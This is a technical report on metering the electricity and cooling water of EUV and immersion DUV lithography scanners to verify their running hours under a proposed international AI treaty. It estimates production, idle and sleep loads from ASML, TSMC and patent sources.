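# Metering the Electricity and Cooling Water of Lithography Scanners to Show When They Run

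## What would a meter on a lithography scanner be asked to prove?

A lithography scanner prints circuit patterns onto silicon. Chip factories, or fabs, coat a wafer (a thin disc of silicon, 300 millimetres across in modern fabs) with a light-sensitive film and load it into the scanner. Light passes through a patterned plate called a mask, or reflects off it in newer machines, and lenses or mirrors shrink the image onto the wafer. The scanner exposes small rectangles, called fields, one at a time until it has covered the wafer. Other machines then develop the film, etch the pattern into the material underneath and add new material, and the wafer returns to the scanner for its next layer. Each exposure of one wafer for one layer is called a wafer pass, and a finished wafer of advanced chips needs dozens of passes.

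How fine a pattern a scanner can print depends largely on the wavelength of its light. The usual rule is

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

Half-pitch, which is half the distance from one printed line to the next, equals k₁λ/NA, where λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k₁ is a process factor that seldom goes far below 0.3. An immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanner uses 193-nanometre laser light and keeps water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to as much as 1.35. With k₁ at 0.3, the half-pitch is about 43 nanometres. An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanner uses 13.5-nanometre light, made by firing a laser at droplets of tin. Most installed EUV machines have an NA of 0.33, which gives a half-pitch of about 12 nanometres at the same k₁.

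Leading fabs therefore use EUV scanners for the finest layers and DUV machines for many of the rest. But a fab can also make a fine layer on an immersion scanner by splitting it across several exposures, which requires extra wafer passes. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC, which can't buy EUV scanners, has made 7-nanometre-class chips this way. An agreement that monitored only EUV scanners would miss such production.

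### Why a treaty would care about installed machines

No such agreement exists yet. The most detailed draft is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban very large AI training runs and track AI chips from the fab onwards. The draft counts lithography machines as AI chip manufacturing equipment. It would halt AI chip production at any facility the coalition can't track, and let the coalition's governing council cap the number of AI chips made each year so that no country builds up the capacity for a sudden breakout.

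New scanners are easier to track than those already installed. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU*, their survey of verification proposals, that a single Dutch company, ASML, makes every EUV machine, so an inspectorate could follow deliveries. Installed scanners are harder to track because their owners can print more wafers without buying a new machine. Scher and colleagues make a related argument for stricter rules on equipment than on chips, because an AI chip stays useful for a few years, while the capacity to make chips can go on producing them for many. They worry in particular about a country that joins an agreement, builds up a supply chain and then leaves.

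Even fairly short periods of running time matter. If, in round numbers, an EUV scanner makes 200 wafer passes an hour, each finished wafer needs twenty EUV passes, and a wafer holds sixty chips the size of Nvidia's H100, then one hour covers the EUV layers of ten wafers, or 600 chips before defects. Scher and colleagues would monitor any cluster with more computing capacity than sixteen H100s. This estimate is generous to a cheat, who would also need DUV passes, memory, packaging and much else, but it suggests that hidden hours are worth looking for.

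A scanner keeps its own log of wafers, times and exposure doses, but the host (the state or company that operates the scanner and has to submit to inspection) controls the building, the factory software and, in the end, the scanner's computers. It could delete entries, or keep one log for itself and another for visitors. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists doctored logs as a way around data-centre inspections, and there is no reason to think a scanner's log is safer. Electricity and heat provide separate evidence, because the machine can't expose wafers without drawing power and shedding heat, and inspectors can measure both from outside with their own instruments. The paper points to a precedent in economics, where researchers compared China's reported growth with its energy use and suspected exaggeration. A host could still tamper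 with the meter or bring in power by another route, but it would then have to falsify the physical evidence as well as the log and keep the two consistent.

### Operating states and supplies

Inspectors want to know about exposures, and a meter gives them power, so they need terms for what the machine is doing when it draws a given amount:

- **Production:** the scanner is exposing wafers.
- **Idle:** it is ready to expose but isn't doing so.
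- **Sleep:** it isn't exposing, and some of its subsystems are off or turned down.

The scanner stays on in all of these states. An idle machine still runs pumps and electronics and holds its temperature steady, so inspectors can't treat draw alone as a sign of production.

Inspectors could meter two supplies, electricity and cooling water. Electricity may reach the machine at several points. In an EUV scanner, the drive laser, a carbon dioxide laser that turns tin into light-emitting plasma, typically sits on the floor below the main body, so a meter on the main body alone would miss the laser's electricity use. Inspectors therefore first have to draw a metering boundary around all the equipment that belongs to the scanner, then meter every supply that crosses it.

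The other is process cooling water, the temperature-controlled water that a fab circulates through its machines to carry heat away. Nearly all the electricity a scanner uses ends up as heat, and much of that heat leaves in the water, so measuring the water gives inspectors a partly independent check on the electricity. Either measurement, recorded over time, produces a load trace.

### Three claims, from easiest to hardest

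A host might use those traces to back up any of three claims:

1. The machine was off throughout a given period.
2. It ran for no more hours than the host declared.
3. Its records match its physical activity hour by hour.

The first would suit a treaty that halts production. Inspectors need a ceiling for the meter reading and two dates. If the reading never rose above the ceiling between those dates, and no power came in by another route, the scanner was off. Inspectors don't need to know much about how the scanner works. Even one reading above the ceiling would need to be explained.

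The host may not want the machine fully off. An EUV scanner keeps its optics under vacuum and at a steady temperature, and restarting one from cold is slow. If the treaty allows sleep instead, the ceiling rises from roughly zero to the sleep load, and the claim changes from "off" to "not exposing". Someone then has to show that the scanner can't expose wafers below that ceiling, which takes detailed knowledge of the machine.

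A cap on output requires the second claim. Multiplying the hours in production by the scanner's maximum wafer rate gives an upper limit on wafer passes. The hours are the difficult part, and inspectors can't work them out from a monthly electricity total. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that a scanner draws 10 units of power in production, 8 when idle and 4 when asleep. Three idle hours use 24 units of energy, as do two hours of production and one of sleep. To tell the two apart, inspectors need the load trace and a rule for classifying each stretch of it as production or not.

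That rule can lead inspectors to accuse an honest host if calibration looks like production, or to miss a cheat if production can pass for idling. Wasting power on purpose doesn't help the cheat much here, because the extra load makes idle time look like production and raises the apparent hours, which the cheat needs to lower. This holds only if inspectors count every ambiguous hour against the host, and a host would want that spelled out before signing.

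The third claim is the most demanding. The host hands over its log, and inspectors check the entries against the trace. If the log says a batch of wafers started at two o'clock, the load should change at two o'clock, and during a logged four-hour repair the load should match that of a repair. Inspectors need to know how much power each kind of logged activity draws, the clocks must agree, and the host must be willing to share a log full of commercial secrets. In this case padding the load does help a cheat, who can try to shape the trace to fit a false entry. A match gives inspectors some reason to trust details that no meter measures, such as the number of wafers in a batch, but only some, because the host could change many of those details without changing the power reading.

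The identity of the chip is one such detail, and a meter cannot reveal it under any of the three claims. Fabs use some of the same processes for AI chips and smartphone chips. Scher and colleagues discuss distinguishing them by features of the chips themselves, such as specialised matrix-multiplication circuits and large amounts of high-bandwidth memory. A scanner's electricity use does not reveal these features. Different patterns may need different doses of light, which could slightly change the load, but the host sets the dose. A meter also cannot show whether the chips worked or where the wafers went next.

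A meter also covers only the scanner it is attached to. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recounts how an early system of nuclear inspections concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) treats this as a general problem of proving a negative, because a state can open up everything it has declared and still not show that nothing else exists. Someone therefore also has to look for scanners without meters.

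### What published proposals say about fabs and power

Researchers have written a fair amount about fab inspections and power monitoring, but mostly separately. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, of which three include fab inspections and five include power monitoring. Their survey classifies power monitoring as a way to find hidden data centres. It also lists eleven policies for tracking new chips, from export controls to financial intelligence, but metering chipmaking machines isn't one of them. The survey groups similar measures together, however, so "chip fab inspections" could include a brief mention of meters.

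The proposals describe a different kind of inspection, however. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors use a fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines to estimate the most chips it could make. That estimate is useful, but it could not confirm a fab's claim to be running at a third of its capacity, because a fab running at full capacity would look the same. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, go further by proposing continuous monitoring, with resident inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits to catch unauthorised production. They rate this as highly feasible within a year. They also want intelligence agencies and an international body to track EUV machines, though tracking a machine would not show how long it runs. Scher and colleagues leave the methods of monitoring fabs to an annex that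 has not yet been written.

The proposals for data centres are much more specific, and parts of them match the three claims. The draft agreement lists power and thermal measurements among the ways to check how AI chips are used. Where no method gives enough assurance, the chips must be switched off and inspectors must keep confirming that they stay off. Scher and Thiergart write that an operator can show that a data centre is doing nothing by showing that it receives no power, provided inspectors know about any backup generators. They also describe "power accounting", in which inspectors compare a site's actual draw with what its declared chips should need. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, come closest to the third claim. In their scheme, power meters or similar sensors help estimate the total computing done in a data centre, and inspectors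 check that the declared work adds up to it. They list the sensors and the tamper-proof enclosures among the things that engineers have yet to design or identify.

Scher and Thiergart suggest giving inspectors temporary access to a data centre while it runs known, permitted workloads, so that they can record the instrument readings and compare later readings against them. This would carry over well to a scanner, which inspectors could stand next to while it exposes known wafers, idles and calibrates.

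Harack and colleagues conclude that power use can help expose an undeclared data centre but reveals very little about what the computers are doing, and that even fine-grained readings from inside the building can't yet identify workloads reliably. This probably applies only in part to scanners. An inspector wants to know which of many possible programs an AI chip is running, but a scanner does one job, and the first two claims only require knowing whether it is doing that job. There are also far fewer machines to cover, with a few hundred EUV scanners worldwide compared with millions of AI chips.

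The readings would have to come from the scanner itself. Koopmanschap and Barten count fabs among the large, steady industrial loads that make data centres hard to identify in electricity records. If a whole fab's power use looks that steady from the grid, a meter at the site entrance is unlikely to show much about one machine inside.

The closest precedent for a scanner meter is one bullet point in an appendix to Baker, which isn't among the eight proposals in the survey. To catch a fab that under-reports its output, Baker writes, inspectors could have "in-line instrumentation" installed on chip-making machines "(or power systems)", and could also check the materials the fab buys and what leaves the site. The bullet point doesn't specify which machines to instrument, what to measure or how precisely, and Baker says the whole scheme is an illustration of what inspectors could do, not a policy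 suggestion. There seems to be no detailed published proposal for scanner metering, and no public trial of it.

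## How much power does an EUV scanner draw when it is exposing, idle or asleep?

A meter is useful only if a scanner's power draw changes with what it is doing. ASML's NXE:3800E EUV scanner used about 1.26 megawatts in 2025, by an industry measure that counts more than electricity. Switching off the drive laser when an EUV machine needs no light immediately saves about 400 kilowatts, so inspectors should be able to tell a scanner with its laser off from a working one fairly easily. But nobody seems to have published the difference in power draw between a scanner that is exposing wafers and one that is idle with its laser still on, and a cap on running hours depends heavily on it.

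### From the mains to the wafer

The light source uses more energy than any other part of the machine. Its power supplies turn mains electricity into radio-frequency (RF) power, which drives an electrical discharge through carbon dioxide gas in a series of amplifiers. The discharge gives the gas molecules extra energy, a process called pumping. A small seed laser then sends short infrared pulses through the gas, and each pulse picks up some of that energy and comes out much stronger. *EUV light source with subsystem(s) for maintaining LPP drive laser output* (Partlo, Sandstrom and colleagues, 2014), a patent held by ASML's light-source subsidiary Cymer, describes four or five of these amplifiers in a row, with 10 to 25 metres of gas in total. Turbines keep the gas moving so that it can shed its heat.

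A weaker pulse usually spreads each tin droplet out before the amplified main pulse turns it into plasma. During the 2010s, engineers worked to raise the laser's output from about 20 to 40 kilowatts, and the share of it that becomes usable EUV light from about 2 to 6 per cent. A 40-kilowatt laser with 6 per cent conversion produces 2.4 kilowatts of EUV light, but the light leaves the plasma in all directions and a curved mirror catches only some of it. According to Laser Focus World's *The secret of EUV generation* (2017), the source had to deliver more than 200 watts for a scanner to expose 100 wafers an hour. *High-power EUV light sources (>500w) for high throughput* (Hummler, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the NXE:3800E's source delivers more than 500 watts, partly because its drive laser is more powerful.

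Very little of this reaches the wafer. Each mirror absorbs about a third of the light that hits it. All About Industries' *New approach for EUV lithography* puts the share that arrives at about 1 per cent. Laser Focus World reports about 0.55 watts at the wafer for 200 watts from the source, or roughly 0.3 per cent.

Roughly one part in a million of the energy an EUV scanner uses ends up as light on the wafer. At a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, which ASML uses to rate these machines, a 300-millimetre wafer absorbs about 21 joules. The whole machine uses 5.5 kilowatt-hours, or about 20 million joules, per wafer pass, according to ASML's *Reporting on sustainable long-term value creation*.

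An electricity meter therefore measures the power drawn by the equipment that makes the light, not the exposure itself. If somebody blocked the beam a centimetre above the wafer, the reading wouldn't change. The meter can reveal exposure only to the extent that the equipment draws more power when a wafer is there.

### What keeps running without a wafer

Air absorbs EUV light, so pumps have to keep the whole light path under vacuum. The pump maker Edwards advertises an upgrade that cuts the energy use of an EUV system's pumps by 21 per cent and saves up to 0.33 gigawatt-hours a year. If both figures describe the same case, the old pumps averaged about 180 kilowatts. For another customer, Edwards reports a saving of 0.443 gigawatt-hours, or 24 per cent of "EUV power consumption", which implies an average of about 210 kilowatts. That is far too little for a whole scanner, so the percentage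 presumably refers to the pumps. The two averages agree fairly well, though both are based on a supplier's figures for its own product.

Keen, Bailey and colleagues (2011), in *Considerations for cost of ownership in EUV lithography*, found that low-power modes for pumps could save a lot. They also stressed that a lithography machine's uptime is critical and suggested installing spare pumps to protect it. A fab that buys spare pumps to avoid interruptions will probably be reluctant to turn its pumps down or off between batches.

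The pumps also remove the low-pressure hydrogen that EUV machines use to protect their optics from contamination, and other equipment then treats the exhaust gas. Edwards describes the hydrogen flow as large and continuous, so most of this load probably continues when no wafer is present. ASML attributes more than 20 per cent of an EUV system's total energy use to hydrogen, which would be at least 250 kilowatts for the NXE:3800E. Some of that may overlap with the pump figures. The hydrogen load also depends on the fab, because ASML expects new recovery equipment to return 80 per cent of the hydrogen and save half of the associated power.

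Temperature control doesn't stop either, because the scanner will print in the wrong place if its mirrors or stages warm or cool even slightly. In ASML's *A sustainability mindset* (2024), the engineer Ton van der Net recalls that the company's first tally of the power needed by an EUV system and its support equipment came to about 1.3 megawatts, much of it for cooling and hydrogen.

The stages that carry the wafer and the mask speed up and brake for every field, so their power use is closely tied to printing. However, they also move during calibration, and there seems to be no public figure for how much power they draw.

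### What the 1.26 megawatts includes

ASML has measured each generation of EUV scanner with the same method since 2018. The last column below is energy per wafer pass multiplied by wafers per hour, as a check that the published figures agree.

| Model | Year measured | Equivalent power (MW) | Wafers per hour | Energy per pass (kWh) | Energy × wafers (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3400B | 2018 | 1.44 | 112 | 12.8 | 1.43 |
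| NXE:3400C | 2020 | 1.31 | 136 | 9.6 | 1.31 |
| NXE:3600D | 2021 | 1.32 | 160 | 8.3 | 1.33 |
| NXE:3600D | 2023 | 1.23 | 160 | 7.7 | 1.23 |
| NXE:3800E | 2024 | 1.31 | 220 | 5.9 | 1.30 |
| NXE:3800E | 2025 | 1.26 | 230 | 5.5 | 1.27 |
| EXE:5000A | 2025 | 1.37 | 53 | 25.8 | 1.37 |

The figures agree to within rounding. The only discrepancy is for the EXE:5000A, ASML's newer type of scanner with a numerical aperture of 0.55. ASML also gives its energy use as 25.2 kilowatt-hours per pass, but that would make its power 1.34 megawatts, so 25.8 is probably right. The machine looks inefficient because ASML tested it at 53 wafers an hour, about half the 110 it can now process.

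Between 2018 and 2025, EUV scanner throughput roughly doubled while power draw fell by about 13 per cent, so most of the improvement in energy per wafer came from printing faster. Wafer counts may be hard to infer from power readings, because a scanner printing 112 wafers an hour drew more power than a later model printing 230. This comparison between models doesn't show how power changes when a single machine slows down, but it suggests that much of the load comes from keeping the machine ready to print.

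These figures follow S23, a guide from the industry association SEMI for measuring the energy, utilities and materials that chipmaking equipment uses and converting them into equivalent energy. An electricity meter would therefore show different figures. As Jones (2022) explains in *SEMI's S23 Standard*, the tester records the electricity, cooling water, gases and other supplies that a machine uses, multiplies each by a conversion factor (in kilojoules per cubic metre, for example) and adds up the results. The total is the machine's equivalent energy, and dividing it by time gives equivalent power.

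Some of that energy never passes through the scanner's power cables. A chiller elsewhere in the building may cool the water, and a gas company may make the hydrogen off site. The conversion factors also depend on the fab. *Revision to SEMI S23 Published* (Nguyen, 2021) explains that the current guide treats water cooled by a refrigerated chiller differently from water cooled by a cooling tower, because the tower uses much less energy. ASML estimates that using warmer cooling water could save about 100 kilowatts per EUV system, or 8 per cent of its equivalent power. Much of that saving would presumably be at the chillers, so a meter on the scanner might not register it.

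Drawing on 150 field reports, SEMI puts electricity at about 60 to 90 per cent of the total energy that chipmaking equipment uses. Applied to the NXE:3800E's 1.26 megawatts, that gives 0.76 to 1.13 megawatts of electricity at the machine. This is only a rough guide, because SEMI's range covers process equipment in general and EUV scanners are unusual machines. TechInsights' *EUV Lithography* gives up to 10.2 gigawatt-hours a year per machine, an average of 1.16 megawatts. That is slightly above the top of that estimate, but it is a maximum and may include some of the cooling.

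ASML's measurements of its NXE machines cover the scanner, the light source, the drive laser, the vacuum and exhaust-treatment equipment, and the related cabinets. This list would be a good first draft of a metering boundary.

### A production load or an average?

The 1.26 megawatt figure may be an average over several states rather than the power of a scanner at full speed. Multiplying energy per pass by throughput gives the same number, but this is weak evidence that the scanner draws 1.26 megawatts at full speed. ASML appears to calculate energy per pass by dividing equivalent power by the throughput in its acceptance test, so the two figures would match even if the power were an average.

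It is probably such an average. S23 covers processing, idle and various low-power modes. Jones explains that, to make machines comparable, the guide assumes a machine spends 70 per cent of the year processing, 25 per cent in idle, rest or sleep, and 5 per cent down. ASML measures its scanners in full production, idle and sleep, though it doesn't say whether it uses those weights. It credits its recent savings mainly to RF Sleep Mode, a feature released in 2024 that saves power while the system is asleep. Those savings would lower the figure only if it includes time asleep.

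Another possible explanation is that the drive laser can be switched off in brief gaps during production, which could lower even a true production average. ASML describes switching it off "for short intervals during system operation". An average over several states still seems more likely, given how ASML describes its measurements.

The production load would then be higher than 1.26 megawatts. Suppose that ASML uses the S23 weights, that the laser sleeps through the whole 25 per cent and saves 0.4 megawatts, that the rest of the machine draws the same power in both states, and that a machine that is down draws nothing. If P is the equivalent power in production, then

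0.70P + 0.25(P − 0.4) = 1.26

and P is about 1.43 megawatts. Some of these assumptions are surely wrong (a machine under repair usually draws something), so 1.43 is best treated as a high estimate. ASML must have the separate figures for production, idle and sleep, because it measures all three, but it publishes only the combined one.

### Does the laser rest when the scanner does?

A scanner needs light in bursts. Partlo and colleagues describe a typical burst as about half a second long, with 20,000 pulses at 40,000 a second. The light then stops for a fraction of a second while the machine moves to the next field, and for longer while it changes wafers, takes measurements or undergoes maintenance. Modern bursts must be much shorter, since a scanner printing 230 wafers an hour has less than 16 seconds for each wafer, which contains many fields.

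In the patent, the laser keeps firing during these gaps but misses the tin droplets. If it stopped, its mirrors and lenses would cool, then warm up again when it restarted, and the beam drifts out of focus as they change shape. Droplets arrive every 25 microseconds, so the controller delays each laser pulse by about 12.5 microseconds and the pulse passes between two of them. The optics stay warm, no plasma forms, and no tin debris lands on the collecting mirror. The patent also covers other ways to miss, such as moving the focus, steering the beam aside, or pushing the droplets off course with an electric field or a jet of gas.

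The laser uses essentially the same electricity whether or not its pulses hit their target. When they miss, the energy ends up as heat in a different place, which might show in separate cooling-water loops but would not change the power meter's reading.

The laser may also appear to be firing on a power meter when it isn't. The RF supplies use a lot of power to pump the gas, and the seed laser only triggers the release of the energy stored there. *Laser produced plasma EUV light source* (Hansson, Brandt and colleagues, 2008) describes a continuously pumped drive laser that makes EUV light in bursts. If the seed laser stops but the pumping continues, the energy heats the gas instead, and the meter reading falls only if the RF supplies turn down.

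However, companies patent many things they never ship. Partlo and colleagues also allow for pulsed pumping and mention changing the RF pulses as one way to adjust the dose of light. A laser that works this way could easily use less power when the scanner needs less light.

The saving of about 400 kilowatts is better evidence, because ASML measured it and its customers confirmed it in their own tests. It comes from turning the laser off when the scanner needs no light, so the laser must have drawn at least that much at those times before the change. An EUV scanner without this feature therefore does not always drop to a low load when it stops printing.

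It doesn't establish that idle and production loads are equal, though. The 400 kilowatts is the difference between a laser that is waiting and one that is off, and the laser might draw more when it is working. Carbon dioxide lasers often turn roughly 5 to 15 per cent of their electricity into light. At 10 per cent, a 40-kilowatt laser would need 400 kilowatts, the same as when it is waiting. At 6 per cent, it would need about 670 kilowatts, or 270 more than when waiting. The NXE:3800E's laser may be more powerful than 40 kilowatts, which would widen the gap. No public source seems to settle the question.

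### What customers have measured

TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, has published results for what appears to be the same feature. It reports that an energy-saving programme for its EUV machines, developed with suppliers from 2024, cut their "instantaneous power consumption by 44%" and saves about 8 per cent of each machine's energy over a year. TSMC began a wider rollout in September 2025 and planned to cover all its EUV machines by the end of that year. It doesn't say what the programme switches off, but the timing and size of the saving both fit switching off the drive laser.

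Dividing 8 by 44 suggests that the machines spend about 18 per cent of the year, or roughly 1,600 hours, in the low-power state. In ASML's figures, the NXE:3800E's equivalent power fell by about 0.05 megawatts between 2024 and 2025. A saving of 0.4 megawatts would produce that fall if it applied for an eighth of the time. Both estimates are crude, but they suggest that even busy EUV scanners have many hours when they don't need light.

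The 44 per cent figure also gives an estimate of the electrical load. If a saving of 400 kilowatts is 44 per cent of the draw, the draw was about 0.91 megawatts before and 0.51 after. The earlier draw is 72 per cent of 1.26 megawatts, well within SEMI's range for the share of electricity. If TSMC was instead counting equivalent power, 44 per cent of 1.26 megawatts would be a saving of about 550 kilowatts, well above ASML's figure. So the figures fit better if TSMC was counting only electricity, although its fleet includes older models and the two companies may have measured different things.

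These figures, combined with the efficiency estimates above, give an idea of what a meter might read. The results are calculated, not measured, and a second decimal place would be meaningless.

| State | If the laser draws as much idle as in production | If the laser draws 270 kW less when idle |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 0.9 MW | 1.2 MW |
| Idle, laser on | 0.9 MW | 0.9 MW |
| Sleep, laser RF off | 0.5 MW | 0.5 MW |

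If a treaty required scanners to be fully off, compliance would be easy to check with a power meter on either column's figures, since even a sleeping scanner draws hundreds of kilowatts. If a treaty allowed sleep, the power limit would be somewhere above 0.5 megawatts, provided the scanner can't stay under that limit and still expose wafers by reducing its laser power.

The difference between the columns matters for a cap on production hours. In the first column, a meter that records total power can't distinguish production from idling with the laser on, so inspectors would have to count both as production. If a scanner idled this way for 18 per cent of the year and was in production for the rest, they would overstate its production time by about a fifth. Using the sleep mode would remove most of that error, but a host might deliberately leave it off. TSMC ties its version to the fab's automation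 system, which the host controls.

An inspector with access to one scanner could probably measure all three power draws in an afternoon by metering it while it exposed known wafers, idled with the laser on, and slept. ASML or any large customer could publish the same three numbers now.

They wouldn't stay valid forever. ASML also plans to let the laser's gas turbines slow down or stop when the system is not in use, which would lower the sleep load and make it easier to recognise. Changes to the laser itself could make exposure harder to detect. Bits&Chips' *Shining brighter* describes a four-year, 12-million-dollar project, led by the US Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, to test a new type of drive laser that could make the EUV source about ten times as efficient. If that worked and the light output stayed the same, the 400-kilowatt step might shrink to about 40 kilowatts, and inspectors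 would have to detect it on top of a fixed load several times larger.

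## What does an immersion DUV scanner draw, and how much of it changes?

An immersion DUV scanner uses much less energy than an EUV scanner, but a larger share of it may depend on whether the machine is printing. In 2024 ASML measured its NXT:2150i at about 170 kilowatts of equivalent power, less than a seventh of the NXE:3800E's 1.26 megawatts. As with EUV, nobody seems to have published separate figures for production and idle. An estimate based on the machine's parts suggests that it draws very roughly 27 kilowatts more in production than when idle, or about a fifth of its electricity. That estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

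### A laser that fires only when triggered

The light comes from an excimer laser. An electrical discharge through a mixture of argon, fluorine and neon creates short-lived molecules of argon fluoride, which give off 193-nanometre light as they break apart. The main makers of these lasers are Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton.

*Laser unit and non-transitory computer-readable storage medium* (Kurosu, Matsunaga and colleagues, 2016), a Gigaphoton patent application, divides the laser's electricity use into three parts: a charger, a fan motor and a standby supply. The charger applies a voltage to a circuit called the pulse power module. When the scanner sends a trigger signal, a switch closes, the circuit compresses the stored energy into a very short pulse, and a discharge jumps between two electrodes in the gas. The fan then blows fresh gas between the electrodes for the next pulse.

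Without a trigger there is no discharge, so the charger has almost nothing to replenish and its power draw should fall close to zero. This is the main difference from EUV, where the drive laser may keep drawing power while the scanner waits.

A scanner needs light only while it is exposing a field, so the laser fires in bursts. Rokitski, Rafac and colleagues, engineers at Cymer, describe lasers that fire up to 6,000 pulses a second. They tested one at duty cycles (the share of time it fires) of 10 to 60 per cent. At 310 wafers an hour, a scanner has 11.6 seconds for each wafer, much of which it spends moving between fields and swapping wafers.

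The fan is a steadier load, and a sizeable one. *Extending green technology innovations to enable greener fabs* (Takahisa, Yoo and colleagues, 2015) reports that Gigaphoton cut a laser's electricity use by 15 per cent with a new gas-flow design that let the fan turn more slowly. A fan's power rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so if Gigaphoton slowed the fan by a fifth (an assumed figure), the fan's power would have roughly halved. For that to save 15 per cent of the laser's electricity, the fan must have been using about 30 per cent of it beforehand.

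Whether the fan slows down when the scanner is idle probably depends on the model and its settings. One patent describes running the fan more slowly whenever the laser isn't firing, and Kurosu and colleagues describe energy-saving modes that depend on how long the laser has been stopped. A short pause could therefore look different from a long one on a meter.

The electricity needed for each pulse also drifts. After every pulse, the controller that Kurosu and colleagues describe compares the light energy with its target and corrects the voltage:

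new voltage = old voltage − k × (measured energy − target energy)

Here k is a constant. Firing uses up fluorine, and if the laser becomes less efficient as a result, the controller raises the voltage. Stored energy rises with the square of the voltage, so a 5 per cent increase in voltage means about 10 per cent more electricity for the same light. Nikon Precision's *Light Source Innovations to Enhance Fab Productivity and Lower Cost of Ownership* (2009) reports that one Cymer laser can fire up to 2 billion pulses between gas refills. At 6,000 pulses a second and a 40 per cent duty cycle, that is about ten days of production.

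Electricity use also doesn't always follow the amount of light. The Cymer laser that Rokitski and colleagues describe can switch between 90 and 120 watts of light by changing losses inside the amplifier, while the discharge runs under the same conditions. Its electricity use presumably hardly changes, so a power meter would barely register a one-third increase in light.

### What the whole machine uses

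The laser is only part of the load. The stages also draw power, and the machine has to keep the immersion water, the lens and the surrounding air at very steady temperatures whether or not it is printing.

ASML includes the scanner, the laser and all gas and water supplies in its measurements of these machines. It rounds their power to the nearest 10 kilowatts, but multiplying energy per wafer pass by throughput gives a slightly more precise figure. The table includes two dry machines, which also use 193-nanometre light but have no water under the lens.

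| Model | Type | Year measured | Wafers per hour | Energy per pass (kWh) | Energy × wafers (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XT:1460 | Dry | 2020 | 209 | 0.34 | 71 |
| NXT:1470 | Dry | 2020 | 277 | 0.47 | 130 |
| NXT:1980Di | Immersion | 2015 | 275 | 0.59 | 162 |
| NXT:2050i | Immersion | 2020 | 295 | 0.54 | 159 |
| NXT:1980Ei | Immersion | 2021 | 295 | 0.56 | 165 |
| NXT:1960Bi, upgraded | Immersion | 2021 | 250 | 0.60 | 150 |
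| NXT:2100i | Immersion | 2022 | 295 | 0.55 | 162 |
| NXT:1980Fi | Immersion | 2023 | 330 | 0.52 | 172 |
| NXT:2150i | Immersion | 2024 | 310 | 0.55 | 171 |

Immersion scanners have drawn between 150 and 172 kilowatts for a decade. An estimate from around 2008 was based on an assumed 165 kilowatts for a machine printing 150 wafers an hour. Compared with that machine, current scanners print roughly twice as many wafers an hour on about the same power.

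ASML's 2020 measurements of three machines give some idea of where the power goes. The XT:1460 used 71 kilowatts in total, so its laser averaged no more than that. The NXT:1470, which has a newer body with magnetically levitated stages and prints a third more wafers, used 59 kilowatts more. The NXT:2050i, which adds immersion, used another 29 kilowatts. The machines differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that the laser doesn't dominate the load as it does in an EUV machine.

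Nikon also makes immersion scanners, but it doesn't seem to have published their electricity use. Nikon Precision names the Cymer lasers used with its S610C and S620 scanners, and gives 60 to 90 watts of light for the S620's laser. The lasers should behave as they do in ASML's machines, but the load from the stages and cooling may differ.

### Estimating the part that stops

Two loads should largely disappear when an immersion scanner stops exposing wafers: the laser's charger and the movement of the stages. The charger's average load is

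light output ÷ efficiency × duty cycle

Lithography excimer lasers turn well under 1 per cent of their electricity into light. If we assume an efficiency of 0.3 per cent, a laser producing 90 watts of light draws 30 kilowatts at the charger while it fires. At a 40 per cent duty cycle, its average draw is 12 kilowatts. A low case (60 watts, 0.5 per cent and a 30 per cent duty cycle) gives an average of about 4 kilowatts, and a high case (90 watts, 0.2 per cent and a 60 per cent duty cycle) gives 27 kilowatts.

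The stages are harder to estimate. The mask stage must move four times as fast as the wafer stage because the lens shrinks the image fourfold. If its moving part weighs 50 kilograms and reaches 3 metres a second, it has 225 joules of kinetic energy. Supplying that energy once per field, for 100 fields in 11.6 seconds, takes about 2 kilowatts, not counting the wafer stage or the heat lost in the motors. So 5 kilowatts seems a reasonable low estimate for the stages.

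The high estimate for the stages' power use comes from comparing two of ASML's dry scanners. The NXT:870 used about 125 kilowatts at 330 wafers an hour, and the later NXT:870B used about 168 kilowatts at 401 wafers an hour. If faster movement accounts for most of that increase, the stages could use 40 kilowatts or more. The middle estimate below, 15 kilowatts, is a guess.

| Load that stops with exposure | Low | Middle | High |
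|---|---|---|---|
| Laser charger | 4 kW | 12 kW | 27 kW |
| Stage movement | 5 kW | 15 kW | 40 kW |
| Total | 9 kW | 27 kW | 67 kW |
| Share of 125 kW of electricity | 7% | 22% | 54% |

SEMI puts electricity's share of equivalent power at 60 to 90 per cent. The middle of that range, applied to a typical 165 kilowatts of equivalent power, gives the figure of about 125 kilowatts. Like the EUV figure, it is probably an average over several states, so the production load would be a little higher.

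Comparing the immersion models also gives a cruder estimate. The fastest model has 32 per cent higher throughput than the slowest and draws 14 per cent more power. If a single machine's power rose with its speed in the same proportion, a little under half of its load would vary with the printing rate, which is near the high case. This is weak evidence, because the models differ in more than speed, and in the same comparison for EUV scanners, power fell as throughput rose.

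Measurements would be much better than these assumptions, and some probably exist. Kurosu and colleagues propose a laser that displays its own power use, either measured by a wattmeter or calculated. Gigaphoton or ASML could probably replace most of the assumptions with a short table.

### A smaller signal, but perhaps a clearer one

imec, a Belgian research centre for chip technology, said in 2020 that EUV machines draw about ten times as much power as immersion machines. ASML's measurements from that year give a ratio of about eight. The gap in the part of the load that changes is less certain.

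| | EUV scanner | Immersion DUV scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity in production | 0.9 to 1.2 MW | about 0.125 MW |
| Drop from production to idle | 0 to 270 kW | 9 to 67 kW |
| The same, as a share | 0 to 23% | 7 to 54% |
| Drop from production to sleep | 400 to 670 kW | no good estimate |
| The same, as a share | 44 to 57% | no good estimate |

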